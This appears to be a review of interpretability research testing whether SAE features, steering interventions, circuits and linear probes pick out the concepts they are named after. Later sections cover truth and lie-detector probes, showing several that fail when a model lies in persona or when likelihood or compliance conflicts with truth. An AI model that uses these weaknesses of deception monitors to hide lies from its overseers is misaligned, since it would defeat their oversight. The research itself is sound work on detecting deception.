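Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often thousands of features fail to activate on text that should activate them, without having to name any of the features. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets of text that activated it, such as sentences about watermelons. They gave the snippets to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it, which is roughly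 its recall on text resembling its own examples.

Most features did well, but a clear pattern in a feature's examples didn't guarantee that it would be active on new texts. Tian and colleagues looked at 1,347 features, from an SAE with about a million, whose examples were easy to describe according to an automatic score. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on at most half the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth.

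The misses could have occurred because the language model wrote texts that didn't really resemble the examples. To check this, human judges compared new texts with the examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it, so bad imitations are unlikely to explain the misses. But the feature may still respond to something that people don't notice. In that case, the mistake is in the human description of the feature, which is too broad.

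SAEs with more features had lower average sensitivity. It was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers designed to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Absorption could produce this trend, because a larger SAE has more narrow features that can activate in place of broader ones.

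Tian and colleagues first excluded features that were rarely active or needed a longer context, which removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rare or complex concepts, which may include deception. Like recall, sensitivity does not measure false alarms.

### Comparisons with people's labels

Zhang and colleagues looked for false positives by comparing features with the first letters of tokens, which are unambiguous. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. This feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and these features generally seemed to respond to a letter near the start of a token, often as the second letter.

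A test that used only the labelled concepts would have missed much of this, because in 61% of cases the feature covered no other labelled concept as a whole and so looked specific. A letter in second place is a neighbouring concept that the list of labelled concepts did not include. Probes usually make this kind of mistake because of a correlation in the labelled data, but here the SAE learned a nearby concept without any labels.

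Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features and probes directly. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models and compared the features with people's labels for 312 bird attributes, such as the colour of the legs or the pattern on the belly. For each attribute, they chose up to three features and measured how well these matched the labels, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of detections that are correct. On the model used for their main results, every type of SAE scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations.

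This comparison favours the probes in one respect, because they are trained to predict the same labels used to score them. Some of their accuracy may come from attributes that often occur together, as it did for restaurant reviews. Klotz and colleagues therefore also made about 2,900 pairs of bird images that differed in one attribute. After changing a plain belly to a striped one, for example, they checked whether the features for "striped" became active and those for "plain" became inactive.

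SAEs that matched the labels better didn't always respond better to these edits. In one common type of SAE, the match improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger set has more features that happen to correlate with a label. Equally accurate probes can similarly differ in what they respond to. In photographs of everyday scenes, where the edits removed an object, SAEs whose chosen groups of features matched the labels better were no more likely to respond correctly.

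An untrained SAE scored close to zero on the edits, as it should. Features that matched unedited attributes stayed stable, which is necessary for separating concepts, but a feature that rarely responds to anything would also be stable. Klotz and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the bird image edits that passed their automatic filter were faulty. They studied only images, so results may differ for language models.

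### Are single features the wrong thing to test?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many disappointing results come from treating each feature as a separate concept. They found that some concepts form curved shapes, which they call manifolds, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The days of the week, for example, lie in order around a loop. One direction can't represent a loop, so an SAE uses several features, each active on one part of the loop.

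For calendar years, in most of the SAEs some features were active for every tenth year, following the last digit, and others carried information about the decade. None of these features represents the year alone, but together they specify it. On this view, a feature that misses most examples of a concept may still correctly encode part of it, so researchers should test the features as a group.

This is a plausible answer for years, colours and temperatures, which vary continuously. A feature for 1987 has not failed if it is inactive on 1988. The answer applies to the results on reasoning only if reasoning also varies in this way, which Bhalla and colleagues did not examine. It also does not excuse false alarms, because if a group of features for reasoning is active on a text about stocking a break room, the group has the same problem as the single feature.

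Researchers also need a way to decide which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues look at which ones tend to be active at the same time, or to exclude each other. They write $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't, and fit a model of how likely each pattern of activity is:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Bigr).$$

Each $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active. Each $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two features after controlling for all the others, and features with strong links, positive or negative, form a group. The method recovered groups for temperature and colour. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which covers measurement uncertainty in scientific writing.

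But features can also have a direct link because two different concepts occur together. Take one perfect feature for good service and another for good food, and suppose again that each is active in half of all reviews and that they agree in 90%. With only these two features in the model,

$$J = \tfrac14 \ln\frac{0.45 \times 0.45}{0.05 \times 0.05} \approx 1.1,$$

where independent features would have a link of zero. The method would tend to put food and service in one group, which is the confusion that the analyst wanted to avoid. Bhalla and colleagues themselves describe grouping features afterwards as unreliable, and as the best option until someone develops methods that look for whole shapes from the start.

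The alternative is to use labels to choose the group of features, and then the rule for combining them matters. Klotz and colleagues count a group as active if any of its features is active. This works for a concept split into subtypes, such as the days of the week, but not for their example of the striped belly. A group made up of a stripe feature and a belly feature would also be active on plain bellies and striped wings, so the rule for that concept must require both features to be active.

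Zhang and colleagues use the second rule and prove when it can work for a standard SAE. Each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. One feature can therefore pick out a concept only if a flat boundary can separate all its examples from everything else, which is impossible if other concepts surround it. Several features together can separate a surrounded concept, provided that no example of another concept lies among its own examples. In artificial data with a surrounded concept, using seven features instead of one raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.89. For sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, however, the best group of three reached only 0.59, up from 0.54 for a single feature. Each added feature excludes some false positives but also some true examples.

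Choosing a group with labels also brings back the problem that SAEs were supposed to avoid. If food and service agree in nearly all the labelled reviews, a food feature can end up in the service group as easily as it can influence a probe. Some groups will also fit a modest set of labels by luck, because an SAE with 16,384 features, the size that Ma and colleagues used for Gemma, has about 730 billion possible groups of three. Klotz and colleagues correct for this luck by subtracting the score that an untrained SAE achieves with the same selection method. The subtraction doesn't correct for confounds, so a group for service still has to be tested on reviews in which only the food changes.

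## Does changing a feature or circuit change only the concept it is named after?

Editing a text shows how a detector responds to it, while steering, or changing a feature inside the network, shows how the model responds to the change. Harding's test of whether a model uses a property works similarly. If someone raises a "good service" feature while a model writes a restaurant review, the review should praise the waiters more without praising the food more. A feature can fail this test even if it responds only to service.

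Take again the directions $u$ for service and $v$ for food, each of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. The probe that ignores food has the direction $w = u - cv$. Suppose that later layers read the two concepts equally carefully, using $u - cv$ for service and $v - cu$ for food. If a researcher steers by adding $w$ to the activations, the two readings change by

$$w \cdot (u - cv) = 1 - c^2, \qquad w \cdot (v - cu) = -c\,(1 - c^2).$$

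With $c = 0.7$, steering with this perfectly discriminating probe raises the service reading and lowers the food reading by 70% of that amount. Adding $u$ changes only the service reading, but $u$ is a poor probe for service because good food also raises its score. So the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it.

Side effects can also come from what the model has learned about the world. Steering a model towards good service might also make it praise the food, because good service is reasonable evidence of good food. In that case the feature could still be accurately named.

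### Steering voice, tense, sentiment and domain

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested detection and steering on the same features. They used grammatical rules to generate 382,459 training sentences labelled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. This method let them control how often two labels occurred together. In the main experiments, they varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. They trained probes and several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and Gemma-2-2B.

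Two of their scores describe how features and concepts match up. Both use estimates of how much each feature helps a classifier predict each concept. Disentanglement measures whether a feature is useful for only one concept. If $P_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$'s importance that belongs to concept $j$, and there are $K$ concepts, then

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}.$$

The score is 1 if all of a feature's importance is for one concept and 0 if it is divided equally among all the concepts. With four concepts, a feature with 90% of its importance for tense and 10% for voice scores 0.77. Completeness uses the same estimates but is calculated for each concept. It is 1 if a single feature has all the importance for that concept, and it falls as the importance is spread across more features.

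All the SAE types had high disentanglement (most features were useful for only one concept) and low completeness (each concept was spread over many features). Other studies of SAEs also found this splitting. A probe generally needed about ten features before its performance levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a single feature might change its own concept too little, but would not affect other concepts.

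For each value, such as past tense or science, the researchers took the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly and steered the model by setting that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's last layer measured the effect on every value. On ordinary sentences, these probes were accurate on their own concepts and no better than chance on the others. Steering raised the intended value but also changed several unrelated ones.

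Mueller and colleagues summarise this with a selectivity score, which is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes in other concepts' values. The table gives the average score for three types of SAE when science and positive sentiment are weakly (0.1) or strongly (0.9) correlated in the training data.

| Type of SAE | Pythia, weak | Pythia, strong | Gemma, weak | Gemma, strong |
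|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Fixed number of active features | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended change is as large as all the unintended changes combined. Each feature can disturb seven to nine values of other concepts, so the average unintended change is about half the size of the intended one at a selectivity of 0.25, and about 15% of its size at 0.84. The most selective feature in each SAE scored between 0.36 and 1.29. A second score, independence, measures whether a concept changes mainly when its own feature is changed. Its averages were similarly low, from 0.23 to 0.76.

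Correlated training data doesn't explain these side effects, because selectivity was higher with strongly correlated data in four of the six comparisons. The choice of features doesn't explain them either. Earlier research had found that the features that detect a concept are mostly different from those that control it in the output, so Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with features chosen for their estimated effect on the last layer. The effects became larger and slightly less selective.

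They also steered pairs of features together. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect prediction. So two features can each change several concepts without interfering with each other, which makes their combined side effects predictable. A researcher might raise the science feature and lower another to cancel an unwanted rise in positive sentiment, but Mueller and colleagues tested pairs only at positive strengths.

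Their method may exaggerate the problem because it raises features to five times their highest observed activation. That is far outside the range that any text produces, and probes trained on ordinary sentences may misread such activations. Reading the steered model's output is a more direct check, but they give only a few examples. In one, Gemma continued the opening "Once upon a time" with a raised science feature and wrote about a girl born with a rare genetic disorder. This story is both more scientific and sadder than the unsteered one, which was about a box of pencils, but one story can't show whether the feature reliably affects sentiment.

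### Moving Paris to Japan

Copying a feature's value from another text avoids such extreme activations. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *RAVEL* to test whether a language model's knowledge of one attribute can change without affecting others. They gave Meta's Llama2-7B the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaced the value of a candidate "continent" feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should then answer "Asia", but it should still answer "French" after the same replacement in "People in Paris speak".

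This gives two scores, which Huang and colleagues average. Cause is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes to the new value, and Iso (isolation) is the share in which another attribute keeps its old value. They tested facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, most of which the model already got right.

On entities that the methods hadn't seen in training, SAE features averaged 48.6% and a subspace found with probes averaged 48.8%. An intervention that did nothing would average about 50%, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of about 1. So these results don't show that either method separates attributes, although a method that made a useful compromise between the two scores could also average about 50%. Karvonen and colleagues use the same average in SAEBench, so the same caution applies there. The best method reached 60.1%. It searches for a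 subspace by trying interventions during training, with a penalty for changing the wrong attributes.

Even this method, which could separate a city's language from its continent, could not separate its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods trained with labels had trouble with the same two pairs. Changing a city's country may change its language through inference, since a model that now places Paris in Japan has reason to answer that people there speak Japanese. Inference doesn't explain the result for latitude and longitude, because little about one can be inferred from the other. The model may store them together, or the methods may confuse them because both answers are numbers of the same kind.

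The result also depends on the layer at which a researcher intervenes. For the country feature found by the best method, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A feature that looks inseparable from its neighbours in an early layer may have a more specific counterpart in a later one.

### Stronger changes have more side effects

Making a feature cover more dimensions of the activations generally raised Cause and lowered Iso in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off between completeness and selectivity when they varied the strength of an intervention. They define completeness as how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity as how little it changes other properties. Mueller and colleagues use the word completeness differently.

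Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The interventions targeted whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other property was whether the nearby noun, "keys", is singular or plural, which doesn't affect the correct verb form. After each intervention, separate probes measured both properties. The researchers trained these probes on data in which the two properties were independent, because a probe that picked up both could make an intervention look more or less selective than it was.

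The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best strength. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, $2cs/(c+s)$, so an intervention that does nothing gets 0 instead of the 50% it would get from a simple average.

| Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to the other side of linear probes' boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
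| Gradual changes that fool a nonlinear probe (three methods) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Repeated removal of probe directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Removal of one learned subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Beyond a certain strength, stronger interventions were less selective, and their reliability leveled off or fell. In layers 1 to 9, the nonlinear methods were the most reliable, so the ranking in the table doesn't hold in every layer.

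Some of the side effects probably come from the probes that guided the interventions. Canby and colleagues left the natural correlation between the two nouns in the probes' training data because researchers can't always remove such correlations. If a probe partly uses "keys" to judge "boy", steering with it will also change "keys".

The removal methods may score low on completeness partly because they create activations unlike any that the measuring probes saw in training. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Changing singular to plural doesn't have this problem. The experiments also checked only one other property, so even the selectivity of 0.78 doesn't rule out large effects on others, such as tense.

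### Circuits that several tasks share

A circuit can also contribute to tasks other than the one it is named after. Most circuits consist of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token's activations separately. If the same heads and MLPs appear in the circuits for several tasks, naming them after one task may be misleading.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared the circuit for working out which of two people received something with the circuit for naming the colour of an object from a list. In OpenAI's GPT2-Medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. In the larger GPT2-Large, five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks. Two unrelated sets of ten from that model's 720 heads would rarely share even one. But in GPT2-XL, which is larger still, the ten most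 important heads for each task had none in common. So a finding that one model reuses a circuit may not apply even to a larger version of the same model.

Removing shared components gives better evidence than counting them. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) studied three tasks in which a model continues a sequence, including one with numerals and one with number words. Removing any one of four attention heads reduced performance by more than 20% on all three tasks. A researcher who had studied only number words might have named these heads after number words, but "continuing a sequence" would be a better description.

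Circuits often share components even when their tasks are less obviously related. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the circuits for all six tasks it studied in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that every MLP appeared in every circuit it examined.

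The tasks may still use different computations, because an MLP contains many features and two tasks can use different ones. A circuit made of whole MLPs is too coarse to show which features each task uses. Comparing circuits at the level of features would show more, if the features themselves are specific.

Overlap also depends on how many components the analyst counts. In Gemma-9B, *K-MSHC* (2025) found an overlap of about 20% between the attention heads for grammar and arithmetic when it included weaker heads, but very little among the strongest. Overlap can also come from the format of the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that two of its tasks both require a yes-or-no answer, so the components they share might combine evidence or might only produce the answer. A third task with the same answer format but no need to combine evidence would help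 distinguish these possibilities.

Little overlap doesn't prove specificity either. The features that Mueller and colleagues steered had separate, additive effects, but most still changed several concepts. To show that a circuit is specific, a researcher has to remove it and check that the model can still do other tasks.

### What a toxicity probe was using

Circuit tracing can also show which neighbouring concept to test. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* traces a probe's score, instead of the model's next word, back to the features that produced it. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are sparse models similar to SAEs, to follow individual features' contributions through the layers.

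In Gemma-2-2B, two first-layer features carried most of the signal for a toxicity probe. One responded to derogatory language about people's intelligence or rationality, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The probe was trained on pairs of texts meant to separate toxicity from its usual keywords, but it still depended heavily on words. It might therefore give a high score to a harassment report that quotes an insult, and a low one to a politely worded threat. Later features could correct for context, so tracing the signal to these two features doesn't show that the probe makes these mistakes, but texts like these would test for them.

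The sentiment probe had a similar problem. Its most informative feature was present in 87 of 100 cases but was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seemed to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. A feature in the reasoning circuit responded to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual". It appeared for 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts, which also suggests that a dataset's wording can shape a probe.

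The study then removed the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe, which lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but moved the toxicity score by less than 1. This pattern is a double dissociation, in which two interventions each affect a different outcome with little or no effect on the other. A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one outcome may just be easier to disturb, an explanation that a double dissociation rules out.

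*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* concludes that a model uses different circuits to represent a concept and to produce output. The evidence for toxicity supports this only for the tokens tested. If the next token has nothing to do with toxicity, removing toxicity features shouldn't change it. Asking the model whether the text is toxic would be a stronger test, because a correct answer depends on the concept. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases. Separate circuits for toxicity and output also wouldn't show whether the probe distinguishes toxicity from rude words.

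### Harmfulness and refusal

Harmfulness and refusal in chat models are a better candidate for successful separation. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, so the two concepts usually occur together, and some earlier research treated a direction for refusal as if it represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2, Llama3 and Qwen2).

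They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it, just before the model replies. At each position, they averaged the activations separately for harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal always coincided in these examples, so the labels couldn't separate the two concepts.

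Zhao and colleagues found the separation by looking at the model's mistakes, which are the cases where harmfulness and refusal disagree. These cases provide the same kind of test as reviews with good service and bad food. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted were on average closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless group. Just before the reply, both kinds of mistake were instead closer to the group that matched the model's behaviour.

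Steering showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions also have different effects, although adding either one to the activations of harmless instructions caused refusals. On Llama3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. A researcher who measured only refusals might have concluded that the directions were the same, but their cosine similarity on Llama2 was only about 0.1.

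Zhao and colleagues then designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to different answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

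The results are good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions are different, because stronger and weaker versions of the same signal should have pushed the answers the same way. They don't show a full double dissociation in steering, because the harmfulness direction changes refusals as well as judgements of harm. This would be expected if the model refuses requests because it classifies them as harmful. The refusal direction may also represent something less abstract than refusal, since part of its effect could be to make words such as "No" more likely.

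The evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm, rather than another concept related to refusal, is less complete. Many of the wrongly refused requests contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill the lights". A detector based on closeness to the two groups at the end of the instruction correctly classified 79% to 100% of these requests as harmless, depending on the model, so it was not just responding to alarming words. But among harmful requests that the models had accepted, it classified 94% as harmful on Llama2, 59% on Llama3 and only 55% on Qwen2.

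The harmfulness direction also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did, so "harmfulness" may be one name for several related directions. Researchers could test this further by comparing requests on the same dangerous subject that differ in whether answering would help someone cause harm, such as a question about how a historical poisoning was detected and one about how to avoid detection.

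## Do truth probes separate truth from likelihood, compliance and common belief?

Researchers train a truth probe to score true statements higher than false ones. But true statements usually share other properties too: language models tend to assign them a higher probability, most people believe them, and a model that asserts them is doing what its developers trained it to do. A probe can learn to ignore some of these properties if its training data includes statements where they conflict with truth, such as false statements that most people believe. Many published probes had no such training data, and they often score false answers above true ones when the instructions call for the false answer.

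### Statements with "not" in them

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained early truth probes, which were small neural networks, on a model's activations for true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions. They left one topic out of training each time, and the probes were still fairly accurate on it. This suggested that the probes had learned something more general than facts about a few subjects.

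*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B and added negated statements. Probes trained on other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, but 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. So would a probe for "true and contains no negation", which would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. The probes seem to have partly ignored the "not" and responded to the claim being negated.

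A method that uses no labels did no better. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and requires only that the two probabilities add up to 1 and lie far apart. A probe that detects "not" meets both requirements, and Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly that in the model's last layer. Their probes gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and were right about the truth little more than half the time.

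Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the activations for a statement as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for statements of that topic and type, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both types of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

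If the training data contains only affirmative statements, $p$ is always +1 and nothing distinguishes the two directions. A difference-of-means probe then learns their sum, $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If the two directions are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe scores the false ones higher. So a probe can be accurate on affirmative statements about every topic and still do worse than chance on negated ones.

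Training on both affirmative and negated statements separates the two directions. In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction, $t_G$, had an AUROC of 0.98. On topics they had left out of training, $t_P$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. $t_G$ also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which was in the training data. However, after they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it failed on other topics. The activations therefore also contain topic-specific features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on a single topic may rely on them.

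Levinstein and Herrmann had also tried adding negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They used nonlinear probes, negations from a single topic and layers near the end of the model. Bürger and colleagues used linear probes, negations from several topics and the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart. Any of these differences could explain their better result.

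Their method also seemed to detect lies. They gave LLaMA3-8B role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent answering a buyer's question about insects. Each scenario had one version with a reason to lie and one without. The method classified 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies with 94% accuracy, although its training data contained only simple factual statements. But most of the lies presumably came from the versions with a reason to lie, so the probe's score could have depended on the scenario as well as the reply.

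### Personas who deny facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Bürger co-wrote, controls for the prompt. It examines what happens when a model plays a character who denies basic facts. The study uses prompts for 15 such characters: five from the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer; five from fiction, including a Party member from Orwell's *1984*; and five from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts describe the character, as in "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist," but don't tell the model what to answer.

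Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions in short sentences, once as a relevant persona, such as a conspiracy theorist, and once as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set, the assistant replied that the landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist replied that the government had filmed it in Hollywood. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly as the persona, and one researcher checked every question by hand. The team counts the persona's false answers as lies because the same model contradicts them when it isn't playing a role.

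They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. All are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. On the original responses from Llama, most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But in this data, false answers always follow a persona prompt and true ones the assistant prompt, so a probe that detected only the persona prompt would have an AUROC of 1.

For the control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer helped to tell the answers apart. The model read the conspiracy theorist's prompt followed by the conspiracy theorist's answer, and separately the same prompt followed by the assistant's answer.

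One probe, developed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, fell from 0.862 to 0.438 under this control. Its training data presents the same true scientific facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe can learn its labels from the instruction without using any information about whether a statement is true. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell further, from 0.901 to 0.328.

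The scores could have fallen because the control makes the model read an answer that it wouldn't have written in that role. To check this, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unexpected one. The first probe scored 0.819 and the second 0.991. So an unexpected answer isn't enough to make these probes fail, but they have trouble when the unexpected answer is the true one.

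### Setting truth against its neighbours

Under a persona prompt, the true answer is less likely than the false one, contradicts the persona's beliefs and doesn't follow the instruction to play the role. Von Klinski and colleagues built separate tests for likelihood, the persona's beliefs and instruction-following. In each test, the false answer ranks higher on the property being tested, so a probe that tracks that property instead of truth will have an AUROC below 0.5.

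The likelihood test uses a quiz in which each wrong answer earns a point. The model first reads 16 rounds in which most answers are wrong. If the next question is, for example, whether 11 is a prime number, "Yes" is correct, but the earlier rounds make "No" more likely. The wrong answer was more likely than the correct one in all 100 pairs of answers. In the original persona data, the true response was more likely in 83% of pairs.

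In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character with a false belief that she may or may not express. For example, Nora privately thinks 7 times 6 is 13, and according to the prompt, the reply may agree or disagree with her. The probe has to score the answer 42 above the answer 13.

In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false answer follows it. For example, one prompt asks for a number in square brackets and then for the sum of 7 and 6. The true answer is "(13)" and the false answer is "[11]". Other examples require round brackets, so a probe can't pass by scoring one kind of bracket higher.

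The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and describes each earlier probe by its training data. "Original" means each answer follows the prompt that produced it, and "shared" means both answers follow the persona prompt.

| Training data | Original | Shared | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
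| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
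| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes score below chance on compliance except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", which is no better at detecting truth. It ranks answers backwards on the original responses and on persona belief, and the same inversion probably explains its high compliance score. Like Klein's conflict measure, this test can give a high score to a probe that detects the similar concept in reverse.

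Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that likelihood and compliance partly explain why probes fail under the shared persona prompt. The table gives only weak support for the compliance explanation. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt has the lowest compliance score, 0.032, but the best score of any earlier probe under the shared prompt, 0.901. Following a formatting rule may be too different from staying in character for results on one to predict results on the other.

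In the likelihood test, the quiz prompt includes a line before each answer that gives the correct assessment, such as "Factual assessment: Yes." A probe could therefore pass by detecting whether the answer matches this line, without any information about prime numbers.

Which similar concepts a probe responds to also depends on the model. The probe that did worst on the compliance test in Llama scored 0.989 on the same test in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. Several other earlier probes also passed in one of the Gemma models. The finding that nearly all the earlier probes score below chance therefore applies to Llama, and a probe that passes in one model may fail in another.

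### Training on answers that disobey

Like some earlier probes, the new probe is trained on true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, both affirmative and negated. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. For example, the system prompt instructs the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled honest and "No" labeled dishonest. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn.

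In the added examples, the false answer follows the instruction, and the model assigns it more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. A probe that relied on likelihood or compliance would therefore get these examples wrong. A probe that relied on disobedience would get the ordinary statements wrong, because there a true answer follows the request to state a fact. Perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests confirm that this training worked, but von Klinski and colleagues say themselves that these scores are unsurprising.

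The persona results are more informative because the training data contained no personas. The probe scored 0.976 on Llama when both answers followed the persona prompt and 0.978 when both followed the assistant prompt. The true answer breaks character under the persona prompt but is the expected one under the assistant prompt, so this probe's score depends very little on which answer the prompt favours.

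Part of the improvement came from reading the activations at a different token. For the probe trained on plain statements, moving from the last token of the statement to the end-of-turn marker raised the shared-prompt score from 0.607 to 0.898, but raised the compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. Adding the disobedient answers to the training data for the chat version of this probe, with no new topics, raised the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000.

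The new probe was weakest on fictional personas. For a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 under the shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world. On Gemma 3, the new probe also scored slightly lower overall under the shared prompt than the best earlier probe (0.900 against 0.934).

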